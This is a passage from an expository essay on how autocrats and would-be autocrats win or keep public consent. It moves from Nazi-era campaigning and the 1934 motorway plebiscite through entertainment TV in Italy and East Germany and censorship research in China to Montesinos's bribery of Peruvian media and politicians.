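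The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. An emergency decree limited the campaign to six days, and Hindenburg barely campaigned. Hitler used an aeroplane to make 21 appearances, as many as five in one day. IFLScience puts his gain at one to two percentage points in the places where he spoke, far less than he needed to win.

A comparison between counties would miss any effect that spread evenly across the country. Selb and Munzert think such an effect was small, because the big media were mostly hostile to Hitler and his party's national newspaper sold few copies. Their design also measures what Hitler's visits added to the work of local Nazis, who held meetings and marches all year. Earlier research in Hesse found that the Nazis gained more in communities where they held more events, although organisers may have chosen places where support was already growing. Selb and Munzert's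 results weaken the idea that Hitler won over crowds with his speeches, but they don't show that Nazi campaigning as a whole was ineffective.

### Motorways and the plebiscite of August 1934

By mid-1934 enthusiasm for the new government had faded, and the storm troopers' disorder worried the middle class. In June Papen, by then vice-chancellor, publicly condemned the lawlessness, and people began greeting him with "Heil Marburg", after the town where he had spoken. The defence minister threatened army action unless Hitler brought the storm troopers under control. Hitler had their leaders murdered, along with several prominent conservatives. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over the presidency, and soldiers swore an oath to him personally that day. In a plebiscite on 19 August, 89.9% of voters approved what he had already done.

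This vote was far from free. At the previous election, in November 1933, storm troopers had guarded the polling booths and the Nazi list was the only one. The "no" votes are still informative, because casting one took some courage and the share of people who did so varied widely by place. In 1934, 24% voted no in Aachen but only 4.6% in Nuremberg.

Voigtländer and Voth (2026), in *Highway to Hitler*, compared the two votes in more than 3,000 towns and cities. Large-scale building of the Autobahn, the motorway network, began between the votes. They found that the government gained ground in towns closer to the construction sites, relative to other places. They estimate that the roads won over between 8% and 17% of the government's previous opponents. In a town where one person in ten had opposed it, that would be one or two people in every hundred.

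The planners might have chosen routes through places that were already warming to the Nazis. Voigtländer and Voth therefore calculated the cheapest route between the cities at the ends of each motorway, given the slopes and rivers in between, and left those cities out of the analysis. Proximity to these routes, which depends on terrain rather than politics, predicted similar gains. Among towns near the planned network, those with and without construction had also given the Nazis almost the same share of the vote in March 1933, about 41%.

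The roads could not have won this support by being useful, since none had opened by the plebiscite. They didn't provide many jobs either. Unemployment had fallen from six million in January 1933 to 2.5 million by the summer of 1934, while motorway construction employed 59,000 people that August. Unemployment fell about as fast in towns far from the construction as in towns near it. According to a 1936 speech in the German Propaganda Archive, a collection of translated Nazi texts at Calvin University, 250,000 workers had found work building the roads. Construction employment peaked at 121,000 in June 1936, though the speech's figure may include people working for suppliers.

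Voters seem to have responded to what the roads represented. Sections that the government had approved but not started had much the same effect on voters as sections under construction. The effect was strongest where radio reception was good, and negligible where there was none. It was also larger in states whose governments had been unstable under the republic. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had ordered work to start in many places at once, which was a poor way to build a usable road but let more people see the work.

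The motorways contributed little to the recovery. Voigtländer and Voth follow research that attributes it mostly to an upswing already under way when Hitler took office. In Ferejohn's model, voters cannot tell an incumbent's effort from his luck, and the German government used its radio monopoly to tell them that the recovery was due to its effort.

Fear may explain part of the result. The diggers may have persuaded some opponents that the government was competent and others that it was here to stay, so that voting no seemed more dangerous or pointless. Voigtländer and Voth think persuasion more likely because Hitler became so popular later. His later popularity is weak evidence about 1934, since it followed several more years of recovery and some foreign policy successes. The two votes also differed in that opponents could mark "no" in 1934 but could only spoil their ballots or stay away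 in November 1933. Nationally the government's share fell slightly, from 92% to 89.9%, so the study shows where the government did relatively well, not that opposition was shrinking everywhere.

### Did the government buy consent?

The German historian Götz Aly gives material rewards a much larger role. In *Hitler's Beneficiaries* (published in German in 2005), he describes the Nazi state as a dictatorship that kept its people content by doing them favours. It spared most wage-earners heavy war taxes, paid generous allowances to soldiers' families and raised pensions. German soldiers bought up goods in occupied countries and sent them home. Aly argues that levies on occupied Europe, forced labour and the property of murdered Jews paid for this and supplied about two-thirds of Germany's wartime revenue.

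The economic historian Adam Tooze objected that Aly had counted revenue but not borrowing. Suppose a war costs 100, and the government borrows 50 from its own citizens and raises the rest as revenue. If two-thirds of the revenue comes from abroad, foreigners have paid 33 and citizens 67. Tooze concluded that Germans had borne most of the cost themselves, largely through savings that their banks lent to the state. Aly answers that savers hardly noticed these loans, and that the government meant to make conquered countries repay them. This is a fair point about how people felt during the war, but by making it Aly concedes that much of the benefit was an illusion.

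*The Wages of Destruction* (Tooze, 2006) shows that Hitler put weapons before consumption from the start. Military spending rose from about 1% of national income in 1933 to almost 20% in 1938, while the government held wages down. Hundreds of thousands of Germans paid into a savings scheme for the "people's car", but none received one. The cheap "people's radio" did reach millions of homes, and it carried Goebbels's broadcasts.

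Aly's evidence comes mainly from the war years, so it can't explain why Germans submitted in 1933 and 1934. The most valuable thing most of them received in those years was a job, which came largely from the economic recovery. But many Germans kept giving Hitler credit, and as late as 1955, almost half of those polled said he would have been one of the greatest German statesmen if not for the war.

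### Voters or elites

In *Ordinary People in Extraordinary Times* (2003), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argues that ordinary people get too much of the blame for the end of democracies. She studied twenty cases from interwar Europe and Latin America and found that popular preferences had usually changed little beforehand. Political elites became polarised themselves and mistook the actions of a noisy minority for what most people wanted. In Italy, for example, the king made Mussolini prime minister in 1922, when the Fascists held about 35 of the 535 seats in parliament.

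Larry Bartels, another American political scientist, makes a similar case about recent decades in *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023). He holds that right-wing populist feeling in Europe is long-standing rather than growing, and that leaders have drawn on it with varying success. He told Salon (2023) that he had examined support for 16 right-wing populist parties and found conservative ideology among the attitudes that predicted it. On his account, people mostly vote for such parties for ordinary reasons, and leaders then dismantle democracy even though voters did not ask them to.

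Bermeo attributes much apparent polarisation elsewhere to new voters rather than to people switching sides, but she treats Germany as an exception, and the election returns support her. Between 1928 and July 1932, the Nazis gained nearly 13 million votes while the total vote rose by only about 6 million. Even if every additional vote had gone to the Nazis, almost 7 million of their gains must have come at other parties' expense. The Catholic parties kept about 15% of the vote, and the Social Democrats and Communists together fell from 40% to 36%. The remaining parties, mostly liberal, conservative and regional, fell from 42% to 11%.

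Bartels's account fits the German voters only in part. Many had ordinary economic grievances, but they backed a man who had promised to abolish the other parties. Some may have wanted this, and others may have accepted it for the sake of work and order. Election returns can't separate the two groups, which is why later researchers ran survey experiments on undemocratic candidates. In July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together received 52% of the vote, so no government that both parties opposed could win a majority in the Reichstag. The Communists' voters didn't want Hitler, but they helped make parliamentary government impossible.

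Elites had begun to abandon parliamentary government earlier, when the Nazis had only 12 seats. In 1930 Hindenburg's advisers wanted a cabinet independent of the parties, and Brüning's early election and austerity then helped the Nazis grow. In July 1932 Papen used an emergency decree to remove the Social Democrats from the government of Prussia, the largest state, and the republic's supporters lost control of the Prussian police.

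The voters' share of the blame is largest for the deadlock of 1932. Hitler would have been no use to Papen without their millions of votes. But he never won a majority in a free election, and two million voters had just deserted him. Hindenburg could have kept a conservative chancellor in office by decree, at least for a time. That would hardly have been democratic either, but it would have kept Hitler out while his party was losing support.

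The voters who most wanted to stop Hitler had already tried to in the presidential election of 1932. The Social Democrats and the Centre Party ran no candidates of their own and backed Hindenburg, because only he could beat Hitler. Hindenburg was a monarchist, and many of the parties' supporters disliked him. More than 19 million people voted for him in the runoff, and he made Hitler chancellor nine months later.

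## Entertainment and political attention in Italy, East Germany and China

The Nazi government used radio to tell Germans what to believe. Juvenal and La Boétie worried more about amusement, which might make people easier to rule by keeping them occupied. Clean historical tests of this idea are rare because rulers who supplied games usually supplied grain, propaganda or soldiers as well. Three modern studies come closer by comparing people who gained a new source of entertainment or news with similar people who did not, for reasons that had little to do with their politics. In Italy and East Germany, distance and hills kept television signals from some places. In China, two economists used a lottery to decide which students could get past the censors.

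The studies also help separate the supply of political information from the demand for it. Supply is what people could find out if they tried, and demand is how much time, money or effort they will spend finding out. A ruler can keep the public ignorant by reducing either.

### Italy: ten years of television without news

Italian law banned private television until 1976 and then allowed only local stations. The businessman Silvio Berlusconi got round this rule by having many local stations show the same programmes at the same time. He launched his first channel in 1980 and had bought two competitors by 1984. That October, prosecutors in Turin and Rome demanded that he disconnect his transmitters, but Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, his political sponsor, legalised the arrangement by emergency decree. The network, later called Mediaset, reached about half the population in 1985 and 98% by the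 end of 1990. It showed soap operas, cartoons, quizzes and sport, and had no news programmes until 1991.

Berlusconi entered politics only at the end of 1993, after corruption scandals had destroyed the governing parties. Three months later his new party, Forza Italia, led the coalition that won the 1994 election.

Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, used the uneven reach of Mediaset's signal in the early 1980s to measure how the programmes affected voters. They calculated the signal's strength in 1985 in each of Italy's roughly 8,100 municipalities, and how strong it would have been without hills in the way. If two neighbouring towns were equally far from a transmitter but a ridge shielded one of them, the shielded town would get the channels a few years later for a reason unrelated to its politics. Among towns in the same small area, and after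 allowing for terrain, those with stronger signals had voted much like the others from 1976 to 1992. Towns with stronger signals were slightly richer and better educated, so the researchers adjusted for that too.

A Mediaset signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 added 0.85 percentage points to Forza Italia's vote in 1994, and the effect was still there in 2008. By 1990, the towns that Mediaset reached early had received it for seven years on average and the others for four, so the effect came from only about three extra years of viewing. If each year of viewing added the same amount, entertainment television in the 1980s gave Forza Italia about 1.5 points of the 21% it won in 1994. Durante and colleagues estimate that without this help Berlusconi's coalition would have lost 18 of the 463 seats that the two main coalitions contested. That estimate also assumes that his main opponents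 would have gained the votes he lost.

Surveys of individual voters show that the effect was concentrated among people who were children or older adults in 1985. Early access made those who were then under 10 about 7.8 percentage points more likely to vote for Forza Italia, and those who were 55 or over about 9.8 points more likely, but had no clear effect on the ages in between. Children and older people also watched the most television.

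The programmes seem to have affected these groups differently. In 2012, adults who had grown up with a stronger Mediaset signal scored lower on standard tests, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy and a fifth in literacy. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. Television may have replaced reading and time with other people. Durante and colleagues transcribed 38 television appearances by 15 politicians and found that Berlusconi used simpler words than his rivals, which may have appealed to such voters.

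Older viewers showed no such loss of interest in politics. They had become attached to Mediaset, and when it introduced news in 1991, early access to the network made them 16.6 percentage points more likely to rely on its news, which favoured Berlusconi. For this group, entertainment mattered because it built an audience for later propaganda.

By 2013 the effect on Forza Italia had disappeared. The towns with early access instead gave about half a percentage point more to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by the former comedian Beppe Grillo, a fierce critic of Berlusconi. Viewers' gratitude to Berlusconi for bringing them soap operas can't explain their support for his critic's party. Durante and colleagues conclude that early viewers had become more open to populists, whatever their politics.

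Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, think the programmes taught people particular values. Using a 2006 survey, they found that early access to the channels had changed people's values, and that these effects were larger and more reliable than the effects on political attitudes. Durante and colleagues' account implies that the channels left some people less able to judge a politician, but if Angelucci and De Sio are right, these people may judge as well as anyone else and care about different things.

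The test scores are too imprecise to show which explanation is right. The true loss in numeracy could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate, and the literacy result is weaker still. Both explanations may also be partly true.

Neither study measured whether viewers tolerated abuses of power, which is a larger problem for the pessimists. Berlusconi had never held office before the 1994 election, so voting for his new party then was not a failure to check a ruler. Early access also did not reduce turnout, as it should have if entertainment had made people indifferent to politics. Berlusconi's coalition narrowly lost the elections of 1996 and 2006, and the second defeat removed him from office, so Italians could still vote him out. The television effect was small compared with ordinary swings between elections, though a percentage point or two can decide a close race.

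### East Germany: entertainment from the other side

West German public television reached most of communist East Germany, and by the 1980s between 85% and 90% of East Germans watched it regularly. It carried serious news, including critical reports on East Germany. Scholars and Western governments generally assumed the broadcasts weakened the regime. The regime had once thought so too. After it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, its youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials that pointed west.

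Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found the opposite. They used a secret survey conducted by an East German research institute between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Wall fell. The 3,564 respondents, mostly students and young workers, filled in unmarked questionnaires and put them in a sealed urn. They rated how far they agreed with statements that they believed in Marxism-Leninism, that they felt attached to East Germany, and that the government used its power in line with their views.

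Viewers and non-viewers of West German television gave much the same answers, but people who disliked the regime may have been more likely to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared places by how well they could receive the broadcasts, as Adena and colleagues later did for German radio. The Dresden district, in the far south-east, was mostly out of range. Of those who answered the question, about 32% in the district watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 98% in the other districts surveyed.

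Suppose average support for the regime is 0.10 points higher outside the Dresden district, on a four-point scale. If television is the only relevant difference, this gap comes from the extra 66% of people who watched it, so the effect of watching is 0.10 divided by 0.66, or about 0.15 points. After adjusting for respondents' age, sex and family background, Kern and Hainmueller estimated an effect of about 0.19 to 0.26 points, which they put at an 11% to 15% increase in support.

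They considered two explanations. News about unemployment, crime and drugs in West Germany might have put East Germans off capitalism, or light programmes might have made a dull life more bearable. Viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference could be due to chance. The effect on satisfaction with leisure was 0.40 points on a five-point scale, which was more than twice as large and much clearer. East Germans also told the state broadcaster's researchers that they wanted more entertainment and less politics.

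The argument depends on Dresden being similar to other districts in every relevant way except its reception. Kern and Hainmueller found nothing unusual in its housing, health services, pollution or votes in the fairly free elections of 1946. They also got a similar result from an earlier survey that included Greifswald, a town with poor reception at the other end of the country. But that survey included only 167 people from Greifswald, and none of these surveys covered older East Germans. Anyone who could watch the entertainment could also watch the news, so the study measures their combined effect.

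Applications to emigrate are stronger evidence, because people could lose their jobs for applying. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per thousand residents, more than twice the average for the districts in the survey. Within the district, counties with no Western television reception had about 6.0 applications per thousand residents a year between 1985 and 1988, while counties with full or partial reception had 2.8. That comparison covers only 16 counties. Reception was clearly not the only influence, since East Berlin had Western television and still had the second-highest rate of the eight districts.

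Local officials noticed the connection. Residents of Weissenberg, a town in the Dresden district, illegally put up a satellite dish, and the postal authorities ordered them to take it down. The mayor and local party officials pleaded to keep the dish, reporting that people had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave East Germany. The officials had good reason to exaggerate, since they would have to face the angry residents. In Marienberg, an order to remove a dish that served 4,000 households caused mass protests. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, allowed almost all private satellite dishes in August 1988.

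In La Boétie's story, Cyrus chose to give the Lydians taverns and games, but East Germany's rulers accepted the idea of entertaining the public only after citizens had demanded it for years.

The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) describes a later study in which Kern matched East German counties that had no West German television with similar counties that did. He found no statistically significant difference in how protest spread in the autumn of 1989. Western television might have kept viewers at home if it made them more content, but many scholars believed it had encouraged protest by showing East Germans that protests elsewhere in the country were succeeding. Kern's result does not mean that information was unimportant, since news can also travel by radio and word of mouth, and people without West German television still learned enough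 to act together.

The extra support that Kern and Hainmueller measured evidently did little to keep the East German regime in power. Young viewers felt a little better about their government in the winter of 1988-89, but by the following winter it had lost power. Mild contentment may keep people from applying to leave the country or starting a protest, yet do little to stop them from joining one that already looks likely to succeed.

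### China: free access that students barely used

East Germans could get West German news by leaving the television on after the film, but foreign news is harder for Chinese internet users to get. The government's filter, known as the Great Firewall, blocks many foreign news sites, along with Google, YouTube and Facebook. Software to get round it is easy to buy, but only around 3% of internet users regularly paid for it in the years before the experiment.

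For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015, most of them from one of the country's best. They set aside 331 who already used software to bypass censorship and randomly chose about two-thirds of the other 1,476 to receive free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months, through a fast service that normally cost $25 a month.

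Only 55% of the students offered access to the uncensored internet and nothing else ever activated it, despite repeated reminders. Among students who won a free subscription to Youku, a Chinese video service, 86% activated it within a week. Regular users of the uncensored internet spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, mainly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

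Two-thirds of the students also received encouragement during the first four months. For two months they got newsletters about blocked foreign news sites and the stories that Chinese media left out, which had no visible effect on their reading. They then received four short quizzes, each of which paid $2.50 for an answer they could find in a couple of minutes on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Among students who had activated their access, average reading time on the site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week.

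The payments stopped after four months, but the students kept reading. They spent more than twice their usual time on the site in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about hidden offshore wealth, and in the week of Donald Trump's phone call with Taiwan's president. At the end of the experiment, 23% of the students who had received both access and encouragement paid in advance to keep the service at a discount, spending an average of $21.50. Including those who planned to buy a rival product, 52% were likely to keep some form of access.

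Reading foreign news for a few minutes a week changed the students' views considerably. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale than that of students who had not read it, and they answered about one more question correctly out of seven on censored events. But the news also made them more critical of China, which made some of their beliefs less accurate. Their forecast for the Shanghai stock index at the end of 2017 was about 260 points too low, while the other students' forecast was less than 60 points too high. They also overestimated American growth by more than the others did.

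Fear seems an unlikely reason for the low demand. Most of the men and women in the study used the service to look at pornography at least once, although they knew that it logged their browsing, and a payment of $2.50 probably would not have persuaded a frightened student to read a banned newspaper. Nor were they naive, since more than 99% knew that the government censored the internet. Chen and Yang think that the students underestimated how much foreign news would add to what they already knew. Students who started reading it raised their estimate of its value, unlike those in the control group.

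Habit is a plausible alternative explanation, since someone who has opened the same site for two months may keep opening it regardless of what he thinks of it. Chen and Yang acknowledge that their design can't rule this out. The students were also young, highly educated and mostly from an elite university. About a quarter dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in every group.

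A bigger problem is applying the results to a whole country. Chen and Yang calculated that free access for every student would raise the share who knew about the Panama Papers by only 3 percentage points, whereas access with encouragement would bring it to 98%. But the government would be unlikely to let anyone pay millions of people to read the *New York Times*.

### Posts that change the subject

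The Chinese government can also keep readers of Chinese sites from paying attention to politics. Chen and Yang cite two papers, from 2013 and 2014, in which Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors prioritized removing posts connected with collective action.

In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), King, Pan and Roberts studied posts that government employees write while posing as ordinary users. They found more than 43,000 of these posts in leaked emails from a propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China, and used them to estimate that the government produces about 448 million a year. The writers mostly praised the country, the Communist Party and its heroes and avoided argument, although many observers had assumed that their job was to argue with critics. Their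 posts came in bursts that often coincided with events that might have led to protests.

This approach makes sense if the danger is that people will coordinate. Disputing a false claim about a protest spreads word of the protest, while cheerful posts about a public holiday give people nothing to dispute. But the study shows only what officials wrote, and readers may have ignored it. Its national total also relies heavily on one district.

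### When people start to look

The students kept reading political news after the payments ended, so at least some of their initial low demand must have come from something that experience could change, whether a mistaken belief about foreign news or the lack of a habit. Downs's theory of rational ignorance could explain low demand, since the students could not vote the government out and so had even less reason to read political news than his voters. On this theory, though, they should have stopped reading when the payments ended.

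The supply of uncensored news still matters. Chen and Yang gave some students the newsletters and quizzes but no way round the firewall, and these students' views hardly changed. Access without encouragement also had almost no effect. A ruler who can suppress either supply or demand therefore need not worry much about the other. Peru's government in the 1990s restricted supply by bribing television owners, whereas China's Great Firewall can be easy to bypass as long as few people want to bypass it. Allowing some people through even helps the government, because it keeps foreign businesses and the most curious citizens from complaining.

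In Beijing, the informed minority was slow to spread censored news to other students. Chen and Yang estimate that a student who had learned of a censored event passed it on to a given roommate without access about 12% of the time. If 5 students in 100 know about a scandal and each has three uninformed roommates, fewer than two more students, on average, will hear of it from a roommate. Students may have talked more to friends elsewhere, whom the study did not track. A scandal that affects people directly might also spread much faster than news about offshore accounts.

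Low demand for foreign news protects a ruler less reliably than it seems to in quiet times, because demand can rise suddenly. When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got software to reach their photographs again and then visited other banned sites for the first time, according to research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts that Chen and Yang cite. Many of them had presumably been content without foreign news until the government took away something they enjoyed. The East German authorities met the same reaction when they tried to remove satellite dishes. Entertainment can also bring people news by accident, as West German television did between films, but a personalised feed or an AI companion might not.

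Access to Western media had opposite effects on people's wish to leave East Germany and China. East Germans with Western television were less likely to apply to emigrate. Among Chinese students who read foreign news, the share planning on graduate school abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21% among other students. The most likely reason is that the East Germans mostly watched entertainment, while the quizzes had led the students to the news. Yet the students who read it were no more likely than the others to report taking part in protests. They had learned more and trusted the government less, but they had no safe way to act together and could not vote the government out.

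## Peru, 1990-2000: buying television to keep power

Unlike China's censors, Peru's government in the late 1990s had to keep news off television channels that almost everyone watched. Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of its intelligence service, did this with bribes and kept receipts and videotapes of them. President Alberto Fujimori had begun to concentrate power several years earlier, openly and with the public's approval.

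### A popular coup

Fujimori, a former university rector with no political experience, won the presidency in 1990. Prices rose by more than 7,500% that year, and a war between the state and guerrilla groups, mainly the Maoist Shining Path, killed about 3,450 people. His party held 46 of the 242 seats in Congress. On 5 April 1992 he sent armoured vehicles into Lima, dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and began to purge the courts.

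According to Infobae's *30 years of Alberto Fujimori's self-coup* (2022), a poll that the firm Apoyo completed in Lima within 48 hours of the self-coup found that 71% approved of dissolving Congress and 89% approved of reorganising the judiciary. *Democracia autoritaria* (Pérez Crespo, 2010) cites a national poll from the same month in which 80% approved of the dissolution. Fujimori's approval in Lima rose from 53% in March to 81% in April, and 51% of people there called the new order democratic, while 33% called it dictatorial.

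Soldiers were guarding newsrooms that week, so some people may have hidden their opposition from the pollsters. But Fujimori's approval was still above 60% a year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Year Later, Peru's Leader Defends Coup* (1993). He had also not yet taken control of the press. The main newspapers condemned the coup, and *La República* left its politics pages blank.

Most Peruvians wanted order and thought Congress was useless at providing it. In December 1991, 67% of people polled in Lima said that Congress was handling the guerrilla war badly, while 58% said that the president was handling it well. Torres (2012) writes in *Popularidad del autogolpe* that people approved of the coup because they expected a temporary measure followed by a vote for a constituent assembly, which took place in November 1992. A poll reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Peruvian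 Opposition Fails to Sap Wide Support for Fujimori Coup* found that 90% favoured a return to constitutional rule.

Some of what Fujimori told Peruvians was false. He accused Congress of blocking his economic reforms, but *Opportunistic Government or Sustaining Reform?* (Graham and Kane, 1998) found that Congress had put up little resistance to them and was much more worried about human rights. Congress had repealed most of his package of decrees on the war, which included prison for revealing what the intelligence service did. It had also set up a commission to investigate a massacre by a death squad in Lima.

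Many people later credited the coup with ending hyperinflation and defeating Shining Path. Torres points out that the government had already ended hyperinflation with the old Congress's support, and that police caught the guerrilla leaders in an undercover operation without Montesinos's help. In 2012, 47% of Peruvians still thought the coup had been necessary, though only 37% said they would approve of it again.

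Fujimori's breach of the constitution was as visible as Weingast's model requires, and the vice-president, Máximo San Román, claimed the presidency, which gave Peruvians a lawful alternative. People in Lima could have coordinated around him, but most did not want to, and 60% rejected his claim. Their motive differed from that of the voters in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, who give up checks to stop the rich from buying the president.

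### Spending where people had voted no

Fujimori put a new constitution to a referendum in October 1993 and won by a small margin. He lost in most departments outside Lima. The government then greatly increased the budget of FONCODES, a social fund for the poor that it had set up in 1991, and changed where the money went. Graham and Kane compared the fund's budget with the votes:

| Department | Vote for Fujimori's side, 1993 | Vote for Fujimori, 1995 | Budget per person, 1991-92 | Budget per person, 1993-94 |
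|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puno | 17.2% | 63.1% | $1.97 | $18.53 |
| Cuzco | 32.3% | 67.5% | $2.28 | $23.69 |
| Madre de Dios | 45.7% | 64.2% | $0.20 | $38.91 |
| Lima | 57.1% | 63.5% | $5.20 | $5.71 |

In 1994, a department with a 10% larger "no" share received about 9% more money, other things being equal. *The Political Economy of Expenditures by the Peruvian Social Fund (FONCODES), 1991–95* (Schady, 2000) used monthly figures for provinces, which are smaller than departments, and found that spending rose before national elections and went to places where it was likely to win the most votes. An official attributed the timing to the weather, saying the fund could not finance projects in the rainy months from November to March. But the 1995 election was in April, so a rise just before it would have come during the rains. Congreso de la República's *Foncodes rima con elecciones*, from an opposition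 congressman's files, also argues that the monthly payments did not follow the rainy season.

It is harder to say how many votes the money bought. Fujimori won 63.7% of the vote in 1995, but the economy had grown by almost 13% in 1994 and the leader of Shining Path was in prison. His vote rose less in Madre de Dios, which got the most money per person, than in Puno or Cuzco, where he had more support to win back. People can also protest more safely in a referendum than in a presidential election. Seven months after his victory, his candidate for mayor of Lima lost and his party won no major city.

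Schady also found that the fund favoured the poorest provinces. Governments in Lima had long neglected these provinces, which received more public money after many of their residents voted no. This looks like accountability as well as vote-buying. The people who took the money gave up little by supporting Fujimori, unless they cared about the checks he had removed.

### What Montesinos paid

The new constitution allowed a president two consecutive terms, and Fujimori wanted a third in 2000. To get it, he needed a friendly Congress, friendly judges on the elections board and a press that would not criticize him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses Montesinos's receipts, contracts and videos to document the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000. Montesinos filmed the recipients taking the cash so that none of them could safely turn against him.

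| Recipient | Payment |
|---|---|
| Alberto Kouri, opposition legislator | $15,000 a month to join Fujimori's party |
| Ruby Rodríguez de Aguilar, opposition legislator | $50,000 a month to join Fujimori's party |
| María del Milagro Huamán, opposition legislator | $30,000 a month to stay in her party as an informant |
| Alipio Montes de Oca, Supreme Court justice | $10,000 a month, plus medical care and personal security |
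| *El Tío*, a tabloid | $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline |
| Channel 2 | $500,000 a month |
| Channel 4, the most watched | $1.5 million a month |

Most legislators got between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, and most senior judges between $5,000 and $10,000. McMillan and Zoido conclude that a channel owner typically received about 100 times as much as a politician or a judge. That ratio fits Channel 4 and Kouri exactly, but Channel 2 got only about 33 times as much as Kouri. They also calculate that one channel's bribe was five times the total for all the opposition politicians, which they put at under $300,000 a month. Their earlier draft put the cost of buying politicians at under $400,000 and the ratio at four. It is more useful to compare whole institutions. Television cost more than $3 million a month, about ten times as much as Congress. The judges cost perhaps $250,000, though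 the records are patchy.

The contract with Channel 2 ran from November 1999 to 9 April 2000, the day of the first round of the presidential election. Montesinos paid in advance each month. In return he approved the headlines and the content of every news programme, and the channel could not interview a candidate without his written consent. He could also ban any journalist from the air.

Montesinos had acquired that channel by force. Its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, was a Peruvian citizen born in Israel. In 1997 his journalists reported that the intelligence service had tortured its own agents and that Montesinos's income was far above his salary. The government stripped Ivcher of his citizenship, and because foreigners could not own television channels, a compliant judge gave control to the minority shareholders. Ivcher said later that he had previously refused a $19 million bribe. His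 treatment led to noisy protests in Lima, condemnation from the Peruvian bishops and a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives, so Montesinos could not easily do the same to every owner.

### What a price can show

McMillan and Zoido infer from these payments that television was the strongest check on the government. They reason that Montesinos knew what could hurt him and paid most to control what he feared most. But a price also depends on what the seller will accept and whether the buyer can go elsewhere.

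Channel owners were richer than judges, so a bribe of a few thousand dollars a month would hardly have interested them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that wealth fully explains why the owners were paid more, since the channels were heavily in debt and their owners badly needed cash.

Bargaining power is a more serious difficulty. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so he needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve legislators to switch sides and five others to inform on their colleagues. If a legislator asked for too much, Montesinos could approach another of the 69 opposition members. He could not replace a television owner this way, because a single popular channel could broadcast what all the others had agreed to hide. Each owner could therefore demand a large share of what the whole scheme was worth.

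Even if a majority in Congress had been worth $5 million a month to Montesinos, he would have paid Kouri only $15,000, because another legislator would have taken the money instead. The low price shows only that a majority was worth at least what he paid for it, not that Congress mattered little, and the same is true of television. The judges' bribes may also have been small because threats had already secured some of their cooperation. By 1997, 73% of judges held provisional posts from which the government could dismiss them.

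The case for television is stronger if it rests on what Montesinos did and said as well as on the prices he paid. He met the channels' representatives every day to plan the evening news. He dismissed *El Comercio*, a respected newspaper, because it printed only 80,000 copies, and worried about Channel 4 because it reached two million people. McMillan and Zoido also draw on Weingast's coordination problem to explain why television mattered. People who see a crime reported on the main evening news know that millions of others have seen it too and can expect some of them to act, whereas people who read about it in a small newspaper don't know who else has read it.

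### The video of September 2000

Fujimori won his third term in May 2000 in an election that many considered rigged. Opponents protested in Lima at his inauguration in July, but he still took office. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Peruvians campaign to overthrow Dictator Alberto Fujimori* calls the protest the March of the Four Directions.

On 14 September the opposition congressman Fernando Olivera played a stolen videotape at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos handing Kouri $15,000. Montesinos told the channel owners to play the story down, but he had never bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to the owners of *El Comercio*, who may have valued their reputation too highly to take a bribe. Channel N showed the tape over and over, and the large channels soon broadcast it too, perhaps because they decided that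 too many people already knew. Kouri spread the story further by saying on television that the money was a loan.

Two days later Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not stand. Legislators deserted his party, and in November the opposition took control of Congress. Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan, but Congress rejected his resignation and dismissed him as morally unfit. Police arrested Montesinos in Venezuela the following year, and more than 1,400 people faced charges over their part in his network.

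Peruvians had long suspected that the government was corrupt, and the tape gave them proof. It also came out when the economy was weak. Growth had averaged only 1.2% a year since 1998, and by January 2000 voters' main complaint was the lack of jobs, so the same tape might have done less damage in 1995. The public also had help in bringing Fujimori down. An insider presumably leaked the tape, a politician dared to show it, and Fujimori's own legislators took away his majority. Montesinos's archive had kept his allies loyal while it was secret, but once one tape was out, they had good reason to abandon him before he or anyone else released another.

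### A ruler who needs a good reputation

Fujimori's Peru is one of the main examples in a theory by the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman. Guriev and Treisman (2020), in *A theory of informational autocracy*, treat the ruler's survival as a problem of reputation. Their model works as follows:

1. A ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small informed elite knows which, but the general public does not.
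2. The public judges him by its living standards, by state propaganda and by what the elite manages to say through independent media.
3. If people conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him.
4. An incompetent ruler can therefore pay the elite to keep quiet, censor the media, produce more propaganda or equip the police to put down a revolt. All of these cost money that could have raised living standards.

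The public in this model can be wrong about its ruler even when it reasons correctly. In an invented example, half of 100 rulers are competent. Living standards rise under 40 of the competent rulers and 20 of the incompetent ones. Of those 20, 10 silence their critics, and critics expose the other 10. A citizen whose living standards have risen and who hears no criticism could be living under any of the 40 competent rulers or the 10 incompetent ones who silenced their critics. He is right to think there is an 80% chance that his ruler is competent, even though he knows that some rulers silence their critics.

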